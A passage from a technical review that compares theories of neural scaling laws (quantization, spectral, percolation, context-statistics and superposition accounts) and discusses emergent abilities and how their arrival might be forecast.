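apart from a factor that is the same for all modes. The cutoff falls as the amount of data grows. A mode whose eigenvalue equals the cutoff still has a quarter of its error. For alpha = 0.4 and eigenvalues proportional to k^−1.4, the modes with between 10 and 90 percent of their error left span a factor of about 14 in rank. In the quantization model with a data threshold of 100 examples, the doubtful quanta span a factor of only 1.2. The exponent is the same however wide this zone is, provided that its width in these terms stays constant as the data grows.

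The two accounts also predict different scaling with data. A mode is a pattern across all inputs, so every training example carries some information about every mode. Each example supplies one equation, and without noise, D equations can determine the strengths of roughly D modes. The error then falls as D^−alpha, the same exponent as for parameters. In the quantization model, an example helps only with the quantum it uses, which is why the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent.

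Equal exponents are therefore evidence for modes rather than quanta, and the refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are nearly equal. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, also conclude from a model of this type that parameters and training data should grow together. But language models learn their own features during training, so a theory with a fixed kernel describes them poorly. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* considers kernel theories of limited use for this reason.

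Like the quantization model, most spectral accounts (those based on eigenvalues) assume one power law to derive another. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), any exponent other than 1 comes from power laws in the inputs and in the target function. In Maloney and colleagues' model, performance stops improving where the power law in the data's spectrum ends, so a finite spectrum limits scaling much as a finite list of quanta would.

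One reason the spectrum may follow a power law is that the target function is smooth on a surface. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of wave patterns with a wavelength above s grows as s^−d as s shrinks, so the kth longest wavelength is proportional to k^(−1/d). If a pattern's strength falls as a power of its wavelength, it also falls as a power of its rank. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) finds that the surface and spectral accounts are equivalent for very wide networks. Under this explanation, the power law that Michaud and colleagues had to assume follows from the geometry of the surface.

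The same paper reports that merging image classes into broader ones left the scaling exponents unchanged, while changing the images had a strong effect. This would be expected if the exponent depends on the shape of the input data. The set of skills a classifier needs should change when it no longer has to tell similar classes apart, although the frequencies of the remaining skills could still fall at the same rate.

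### One surface or many clusters

Real data might contain both separate skills and smooth functions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines them using percolation theory, the mathematics of how random connections form clusters. If someone colours a small fraction of the squares in a large grid at random, the coloured squares form many small, connected islands. Above a critical density of coloured squares, one island stretches across the whole grid. Exactly at the critical density, the islands come in all sizes, and the number of each size follows a power law.

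In Brill's model, the points of the grid are possible inputs. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same function gives the right answer for both, and connected points form clusters. Chess notation and Shakespearean sonnets would probably belong to different clusters, because rules for continuing one are useless for the other. Each cluster acts as a quantum, and its size determines how often the quantum is useful.

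At or below the critical density, the data form many separate clusters, as the quantization model requires. Well above it, one cluster contains most of the data and Sharma and Kaplan's theory applies. At the critical density, in six or more dimensions, percolation theory implies, with no free constants, that the size of the kth largest cluster is proportional to k^−2, so alpha is 1. Deriving the power law in this way is the main advance over the original quantization model, which assumes it.

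Brill suggests why real datasets might lie near the critical density. Far below it, almost nothing learned about one input helps with another, so a network could only memorise. Far above it, the data form one surface with so many dimensions that improvement is extremely slow. People may therefore tend to collect and train on data in between. This is plausible, but no measurement of real text has yet confirmed it.

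In this model, a network can learn a quantum partially. Each cluster is a four-dimensional surface with its own smooth function, which a network can fit with more or fewer pieces. For the kind of network in Sharma and Kaplan's theory, doubling the capacity devoted to one cluster halves the loss on it. Brill calculates that the best division of capacity gives the largest cluster about ten times as much as the tenth largest, and none to clusters beyond a certain rank. As networks grow, the loss on a rare cluster should stay flat until the network starts to model it and then decline gradually. The quantization model instead predicts that the loss drops straight to its minimum, so loss curves for single skills across many network sizes could distinguish the two models.

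The predicted exponents are higher than the measured ones. For data, the model predicts 0.5, while the Chinchilla refit found 0.37. For parameters, it predicts 1 if a network's capacity is proportional to its parameter count. If capacity instead grows with the network's width, the prediction is 0.387, close to the refitted 0.35. Brill doesn't choose between these two assumptions. He treats the predictions as the best possible scaling, which current models may not have reached, so a measured exponent below the prediction can't be evidence against the theory.

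Brill tested the formulas on simulated clusters, and they matched the results well when averaged over 50 random datasets. But the learner was a version of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the closest training point, and it was given the correct cluster for every point. Brill also fitted a separate constant to each cluster. The experiment mainly checks the derivation, and doesn't show that neural networks find such clusters or that text contains them.

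### How much earlier text a model can use

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* makes the most precise predictions for language. It explains the data exponent by how much of the preceding text a model can use. With little training data, a model can learn only how nearby tokens affect the next one. More data lets it use tokens further back, and these gains produce the power law.

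The first quantity in the theory is the correlation between tokens n positions apart, which falls as n^−beta. A sample of P training tokens also contains accidental correlations of about 1/√P. The model can detect the real correlation only if it is larger than the accidental ones, so the greatest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2 × beta)). The other quantity is the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, which approaches its floor as n^−gamma. Putting the usable distance into this formula gives

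excess loss proportional to P^(−gamma/(2 × beta))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, gamma is 0.325 and beta is 0.88. Ten times as much training text lets a model use context from 3.7 times as far back and cuts the excess loss by 35 percent. The table gives the predictions for TinyStories and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | gamma | beta | Predicted data exponent |
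|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The team then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their error margins over most of the range. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling, and they approximately did. When the team used values of beta or gamma well outside the measured range, the curves generally no longer coincided. These results are much stronger evidence than a good fit to a single curve with adjustable constants.

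The prediction depends partly on trained models. Even a large text contains too few repetitions of long contexts to calculate gamma by counting, so the team estimated it from how a trained model's loss falls with context length. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that gamma is a property of the text. The rescaling also subtracts no loss floor. A floor well above zero would change the fitted values, and its effect would grow as a model's loss approached it.

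The theory covers only the case where data is limited, and has no formula for scaling with the number of parameters. The tests involved usable distances of a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. The team leaves open whether the same mechanism sets the exponent at that scale.

This theory resembles the quantization model in that each distance has a data threshold. The data needed to use tokens n positions back grows as n^(2 × beta), and the gain from using them shrinks as n^−(gamma+1). In the quantization model, a quantum's frequency determines both the data needed to learn it and the gain from learning it. If the same were true of distances, 2 × beta would equal gamma + 1. But 2 × beta is 1.76 for TinyStories and 1.88 for WikiText, while gamma + 1 is 1.33 and 1.27. Forcing them to be equal would give exponents of 0.25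 and 0.21, well above the successful predictions. Distances therefore can't simply replace quanta in Michaud and colleagues' derivation.

The two theories could be compared more directly on predictions that need little context. In TinyStories, the loss on tokens with up to 12 preceding tokens approached its limit faster than the average loss fell, as the context theory requires. The quantization model does not explain this unless rare quanta mostly depend on distant text. Many rare facts, such as the capital of a small country, need only a few words of context. If the loss on such predictions kept falling slowly with more data, and this fall accounted for most of the remaining improvement, the context theory would be missing the main cause of scaling.

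### Too many features for the available dimensions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute the parameter exponent to the limited number of dimensions in a network's representations. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens may have a width of only a few thousand, so it can't give every token a direction perpendicular to all the others. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

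The team studied this in a small network that compresses inputs with up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. With weak superposition, a network of width m stores roughly the m most common features and discards the rest. This is the quantization model with features in place of quanta, and if feature frequencies follow a power law, the loss falls as m^−alpha.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, but the features interfere with one another. A network of width m stores them as directions in m dimensions, and when many directions are spread out, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. This is 0.01 at a width of 100 and 0.0025 at a width of 400. Since the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, four times the width gives a quarter of the loss.

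This result hardly depends on the feature frequencies. In the simulations with strong superposition, the loss followed a power law in width even when frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank. With weak superposition, it followed a power law only when the frequencies did. The width exponent was about 1 for any alpha below 0.5 and about 2 × alpha above that. (The paper defines alpha to be 1 larger than it is here.) Liu and colleagues observed this rule for the exponent in simulations and can only partly explain it.

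They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' token directions fell roughly as 1/width. After they subtracted a floor from the loss for each model family and test set, the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a width exponent of 1 corresponds to a parameter exponent of 0.4. The refitted Chinchilla exponent is 0.35.

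These are good matches for a theory that isn't fitted to any property of the text, but larger models are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from processing in a transformer's layers, which their small network doesn't have. They suppose that this part falls at a similar rate, because model designers balance width against depth. Models with the same depth and different widths would test the theory more cleanly. The theory also doesn't predict how loss changes with data or training steps.

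An experiment could distinguish the superposition explanation from the quantization model without identifying any quanta. In the small network, the team controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay, the penalty on large weights, and the exponent changed although the data stayed the same. If a similar intervention changed the parameter exponent of language models trained on the same text, the frequencies of skills in the text could not be what sets the exponent. Both theories could still be partly right. Width might limit how accurately a model represents words and concepts, while the layers learn discrete skills for using them.

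### A common formula for unlearned patterns

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) propose something close to a generalised quantization model, which they present as a unification of neural scaling laws. They assume that a task consists of separate patterns with power-law frequencies, and that networks learn common patterns first. The loss is the sum, over all patterns, of each pattern's frequency multiplied by the share of it still unlearned. The "effective frontier" is the rank that separates learned patterns from unlearned ones, and parameters, data and training steps each move it at their own rate.

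The unlearned share can take any value between 0 and 1, so learning may be gradual. The definition of the frontier requires the zone of partly learned patterns to become negligible relative to the frontier's rank as resources grow. The paper's basic rule for data doesn't meet this requirement because it uses Hutter's formula, in which this zone spans the same factor in rank however much data there is. The predicted exponent is still alpha/(alpha+1).

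The theory also allows the number of patterns a network can hold to grow more slowly than its parameter count, as N to some power between 0 and 1. The parameter exponent is multiplied by that power, so the data exponent can be the larger one, as in the Chinchilla refit. A data exponent of 0.37 implies an alpha of 0.59, and a power of 0.6 then gives the measured parameter exponent of 0.35. But the power is adjustable, so almost any pair of exponents would fit, and the two measurements no longer test the theory.

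In Zou and colleagues' account, the worst bottleneck alone determines the loss when several resources are scarce. They argue that this reconciles the advice of Kaplan and colleagues with the Chinchilla findings, because different bottlenecks were active in the two sets of experiments. The original theory has the same rule, and Xu and colleagues' experiments with limited text are evidence against both.

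Zou and colleagues attribute the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws even when the data had no power law, but their experiments used random walks, which are sequences that move at random between connected points in a network. Zipf-like data could still be the cause of the power law in the loss for language.

### Which accounts could fail a test

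Michaud conceded in 2026 that he knew of no clean experiment that could falsify the quantization hypothesis. The claim that skills are discrete is the hardest part to test. Experiments can contradict the relation that the original derivation predicts between the parameter and data exponents, but supporters can account for a mismatch by changing their assumptions about how much capacity or data each quantum takes. They can also explain a gradual loss curve by assuming that many quanta affect the same token.

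Some rival theories have a similar problem. For language, Sharma and Kaplan's theory gives only a lower bound on the exponent. An estimated dimension of 30 would have contradicted the theory by requiring an exponent of at least 0.13, higher than the measured one, but the mismatch could have been attributed to errors in estimating the dimension. Brill's model gives exact exponents but treats them as limits that networks may not reach.

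The context theory does better, because its predictions for two texts had error margins and could have been wrong. The superposition theory also predicted a specific number, although depth effects make the comparison less strict. Both deserve more confidence than the quantization model as explanations of the exponents they cover. Neither theory shows whether skills are discrete. A model could gain many all-or-nothing skills as its usable context grew, and the loss would still follow the context theory's formula.

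Changing the frequencies in the training data would test several accounts at once. Suppose researchers altered a text collection so that the frequency of the kth skill fell as k^−1.4 instead of k^−1.1, which would raise alpha from 0.1 to 0.4. The following predictions come from the formulas, and nobody has run this experiment on language.

| Account | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
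| Quantization model | Rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | Rises from 0.09 to 0.29 |
| Smooth function on a surface | Changes only if the surface's dimension does | Changes only if the surface's dimension does |
| Usable context | No prediction | Changes only if gamma/(2 × beta) does |
| Strong superposition | Stays near 0.4 | No prediction |

Michaud and colleagues varied alpha this way in their parity experiments, and the exponents rose with it. Researchers can't yet list the quanta in language, but they could change how often particular facts or topics appear and then remeasure gamma, beta and the dimension.

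Even if the exponents followed the frequencies, this would support only the quantization model's claims about frequency. Testing whether skills are discrete would still require comparing the loss on each altered fact or topic across many seeds and network sizes.

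## Emergent abilities and forecasting

The quantization model offers a simple account of emergent abilities. If a task needs a skill that only sufficiently large networks learn, the ability to do the task can appear suddenly as network size increases. But a test score can also jump when nothing in the network changes abruptly, so a jump alone is poor evidence for discrete skills.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

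*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is 10 tokens long, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
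|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A modest rise in accuracy per token, from 0.80 to 0.95, lifts the exact-match score from about 0.11 to 0.60. Small test sets make the rise look even more sudden. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, a model has a 91 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, although its true success rate isn't zero. Multiple-choice scores can also jump after a small change in the model. With two options, moving the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on that question from 0 to 1.

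Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

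Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice. They also created a jump on purpose by training small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

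These results show that a metric can create a jump, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth. The largest of the four GPT-3 models had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so an abrupt change between those sizes would look like a gradual one. The 92 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tests use the two metrics.

The formula p^10 depends on the tokens being independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. An average accuracy of 0.80 per token could mean that the model gets 80 percent of answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, for an exact-match score of 0.80. It could also mean that the model always gets the same eight positions right and the other two wrong, for a score of zero. In the second case, learning the last two positions would cause a real jump.

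The metric argument is compatible with quanta. Average accuracy per token can rise smoothly because a model is learning many separate skills, just as average loss can fall smoothly. In Nanda and Lieberum's addition experiment, for example, each digit of the answer had its own sudden drop in loss. Schaeffer and colleagues call the quantization model "a very interesting hypothesis" and don't claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

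### Thresholds under continuous metrics

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation in 2022. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit and still saw jumps. But two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves change sharply. BLEU compares runs of up to four words, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it can score a perfect three-word answer as zero because the answer has no four-word run to match.

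Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

Du and colleagues found that scores on eight tasks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four tasks were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two sets of mathematical word problems. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. For the exams, the threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option, a continuous measure. They did not report this check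 for the word problems.

Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, one of the continuous metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Du and colleagues found that the score improved before the threshold too, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability.

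A model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. If a model answering four-option questions puts 70 percent on an option picked at random and 10 percent on each of the others, its average score is 1.02. If it instead puts 25 percent on every option, the score improves to 0.75. A smoothly improving Brier score may therefore partly reflect better-calibrated guessing.

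Data from Wei and colleagues show a similar effect in Google's LaMDA models. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of both the right and wrong options rose with model size while accuracy was still at chance. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. For example, if a model picks one of two options at random and gives it 99 percent probability, its average loss is 3.3 bits on both the right option and the wrong one. If it gives each option 50 percent, both losses are 1 bit.

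The right and wrong options separated only at larger sizes, and accuracy then rose substantially. The loss on the right answer had therefore been improving before the models could distinguish it from the wrong options. This weakens the claim that a smooth loss curve means smooth progress in an ability, although one of the three tasks had only 32 questions. The data also don't show that the separation was abrupt.

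Du and colleagues' results fit the quantization model in one respect. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more data. The original theory predicts this because the number of quanta determines both the loss and the abilities, but any theory in which abilities depend on the loss would predict the same.

The shared threshold is harder to explain. If each of the four tasks depended on its own rare quantum, the thresholds should differ. A common prerequisite could align them, but it can't simply be the multiple-choice format, because the word problems aren't multiple choice and a reading test with the same format as MMLU improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks are just harder. The gradual improvement after the threshold would make sense if a few shared skills made many separate facts usable,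 but nobody has identified those skills.

### Different outcomes from the same training

Zhao and colleagues found that networks of the same size split into successes and failures depending on the random seed, which complicates both sides of the dispute. The two groups remained distinct under continuous measures of loss, so the choice of metric can't explain the split. But a jump between two model sizes doesn't necessarily mark the size at which an ability becomes possible. On a counting task, one seed produced a sudden jump as networks grew and another produced nearly a straight line, with identical data and settings.

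They also varied how often the training text exercised a skill by changing the share of MMLU questions in the mixture used to retrain their half-billion-parameter language model. At 5 percent, almost all the retrained models failed to answer in the required format. At 10 percent, some succeeded and some failed, and above 20 percent, all succeeded. With a model three times as large, all runs succeeded at 10 percent.

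A higher frequency therefore raised the chance of successful learning, as the quantization model would suggest. But with a data threshold of 100 examples or more, the original theory predicts that almost all or almost none of the networks with a given size and training set will have a particular quantum. The experiment also mostly concerned the answer format, since the models recovered only part of their earlier knowledge.

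In a grammar experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. Most six-layer networks applied the structural rule almost perfectly, but some applied the word-order rule just as consistently. This is good evidence of all-or-nothing learning, but the quantization model's single ordered list of quanta does not allow for two competing solutions.

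*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the seed comparison to ten Pythia runs at each of several sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, some runs of the smallest models never succeeded. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, every run succeeded, but at different times in training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. The study counts an ability as present once the right token becomes the most probable one, so these times alone can't show whether the change was abrupt.

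### The weak quanta hypothesis

In 2026, Michaud proposed the weak quanta hypothesis, a more modest version of his theory. It holds that networks learn only some skills discretely, whereas the original theory treats everything a network learns as discrete. The weaker version fits the evidence better. Some drops in the Pythia models' loss on individual tokens stayed sharp with new random seeds, and others didn't. Du and colleagues also found some tasks where performance improved only past a threshold and others where it improved steadily.

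However, the weaker hypothesis loses most of the explanation of scaling laws. Suppose discrete skills account for a tenth of the excess loss and gradual improvement for the rest. The slope of the total loss then depends mainly on the gradual part, for which the hypothesis has no formula. The discrete skills could still explain some emergent abilities, since a skill can greatly affect a test score while barely changing the average loss.

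The hypothesis is also very easy to satisfy, because a single discrete skill would be enough, and induction heads may already qualify. To be testable, it would have to specify which skills are discrete or what share of the loss they account for. Researchers could then train models with different random seeds and check whether the losses on those skills fall into two groups.

### Turning a frequency into a forecast

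Forecasting matters because larger models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning, a worry in AI safety that Schaeffer and colleagues point to. Extending a flat performance curve to larger models does not help predict when an ability will appear. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM model later scored above chance without a major change of architecture, but only at 540 billion parameters.

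The quantization model offers a forecast that doesn't require a trend in the score. For a quantum that a share p of tokens uses, the threshold of tau relevant examples gives

data needed = tau / p

If an estimate of how often a skill is useful is off by a factor of ten, the forecast of how much data the network needs to learn it will be off by the same factor. Suppose a skill has a threshold of 1,000 examples and is thought to be useful on one token in a billion. The network would then need a trillion tokens to learn it. If the skill is actually useful on only one token in 10 billion, the network would need 10 trillion.

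An error in tau has the same effect. If both numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the forecast ranges from 10 billion to 100 trillion tokens. Both numbers are hard to estimate. Attempts to count quanta by clustering gradients gave very rough frequencies, and in the parity experiments tau changed by at least a factor of ten depending on what else was in the training data.

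One advantage of the formula for data is that it doesn't use alpha. A forecast in parameters needs the quantum's rank, because the network must also have room for all the more common quanta. For a use frequency of one in a billion, the rank is about 1.2 million if alpha is 0.4 and 18 million if alpha is 0.1. The forecast number of parameters would therefore differ by a factor of 15 even if the frequency were known exactly.

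A useful test usually requires several skills. If a task needs three quanta that are used once in every 10 million, 100 million and one billion tokens, and the network must see 1,000 uses of each to learn it, the network learns them after 10 billion, 100 billion and one trillion tokens. Its score on the task may stay at zero until it learns the last one. A forecaster would therefore have to know which skills the task needs, and overlooking a single rare skill would make the forecast much too early.

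The formula also implies that a relatively small number of extra examples could make an ability emerge earlier. Some evidence supports this. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting emergent capabilities by finetuning* that extra training on a task can make an ability emerge at a smaller scale. This suggests that some smaller models have enough capacity for the task but have seen too few examples of it.

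### Forecasts that researchers have checked

Nobody appears to have estimated how often a skill is used in ordinary text, published a forecast from tau/p, and then checked it against a new language model. The closest successes are in toy tasks, where the experimenters set the frequencies themselves and could measure the threshold on one subtask before predicting others.

Two papers from 2026 do make forecasts, using other signals. *The Kinetics of Training* predicts when an ability will appear during training from an earlier change in the mechanism behind it. The researchers fitted a constant to five Pythia models, then used it unchanged to predict the timing in six others. All six predictions fell within the 25 percent margin the researchers had set beforehand, with a median error of 5 percent. Another version used only one attention measurement from the first 0.36 percent of training and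 had a median error of 12.8 percent.

This record is much better than the frequency forecast's, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six new models were Pythia variants trained on deduplicated text, so they were probably similar to the models used for the fit. The result is also consistent with the random timing across seeds, because chance may determine when the mechanism starts to form in a run, and the rest may then follow a predictable schedule.

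Such forecasts also need to be tested on runs in which the ability never arrives. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) includes 18 such runs, in which the researchers deliberately blocked the ability, for instance by removing the necessary training data. Their system raised no false alarms, but a system with a 15 percent false-alarm rate would still raise none in 18 runs about one time in 20.

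Both papers concern timing within a training run. The frequency forecast is more ambitious because it would in principle work before training starts, and for abilities no existing model has.

### Missing skills behind a healthy loss curve

A loss curve that follows its expected power law doesn't show that a network is learning every skill. The quantization model itself implies this. Suppose a network never learns quanta M, 2M, 3M and so on, but learns all the others in order. The frequency of quantum number j × M is

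(j × M)^−(alpha+1) / zeta(alpha+1) = M^−(alpha+1) × p_j

Because the frequencies p_j add up to 1, the missing quanta have a combined frequency of M^−(alpha+1). Each prediction that needs one of them costs an extra b − a, however large the network becomes. Beyond rank n, the network can still learn a share 1 − 1/M of the quanta, and their combined frequency shrinks as n^−alpha, as before. The loss is therefore approximately

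L_n = a + (b − a) × M^−(alpha+1) + (1 − 1/M) × K × n^−alpha

where K is the constant (b − a) / (alpha × zeta(alpha+1)) from the original derivation. The second term doesn't depend on n, so it raises the floor. The last term has a slightly smaller constant but the same exponent. Missing one quantum in every M leaves the slope of the excess loss unchanged.

For alpha = 0.4, missing every tenth quantum raises the floor by 4 percent of b − a, or 0.2 bits if b − a is 5 bits. Missing every hundredth raises it by only 0.008 bits, which is less than the 0.03 bits of chance variation between Kaplan and colleagues' training runs. Researchers can't use a higher floor as a warning sign because they don't know the true floor and have to estimate it from the same curve. For models trained on one collection of web text, Xu and colleagues' fits gave estimates from 0 to 2.44 nats.

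The loss curve can look better when a network misses more quanta. If the share of quanta that a network can ever learn falls with rank k as k^−0.1, it misses a growing share of the rarer ones. For alpha = 0.4, its loss then approaches a higher floor as n^−0.5, which is steeper than the n^−0.4 of a network that misses nothing.

Such gaps could arise if some skills are nearly impossible to learn from the available examples. In the compositional parity experiment, for instance, no network trained only on the composite task learned it. Finding such a gap requires testing the skill directly.

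### Abilities gained outside pretraining

All these formulas describe pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. They don't cover gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts at a task. How often a skill helps to predict text doesn't determine how often it earns a reward, so tau/p doesn't predict when a model will learn an ability through reinforcement learning.

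Other changes can raise a score without further pretraining. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning (extra training on examples of following instructions) can improve results on unfamiliar tasks, including MMLU and mathematical word problems. Among the models that Wei and colleagues surveyed, writing out intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition in those with about 40 million parameters or more. A model that can call a calculator may multiply long numbers correctly without having learned the quantum for multiplication.
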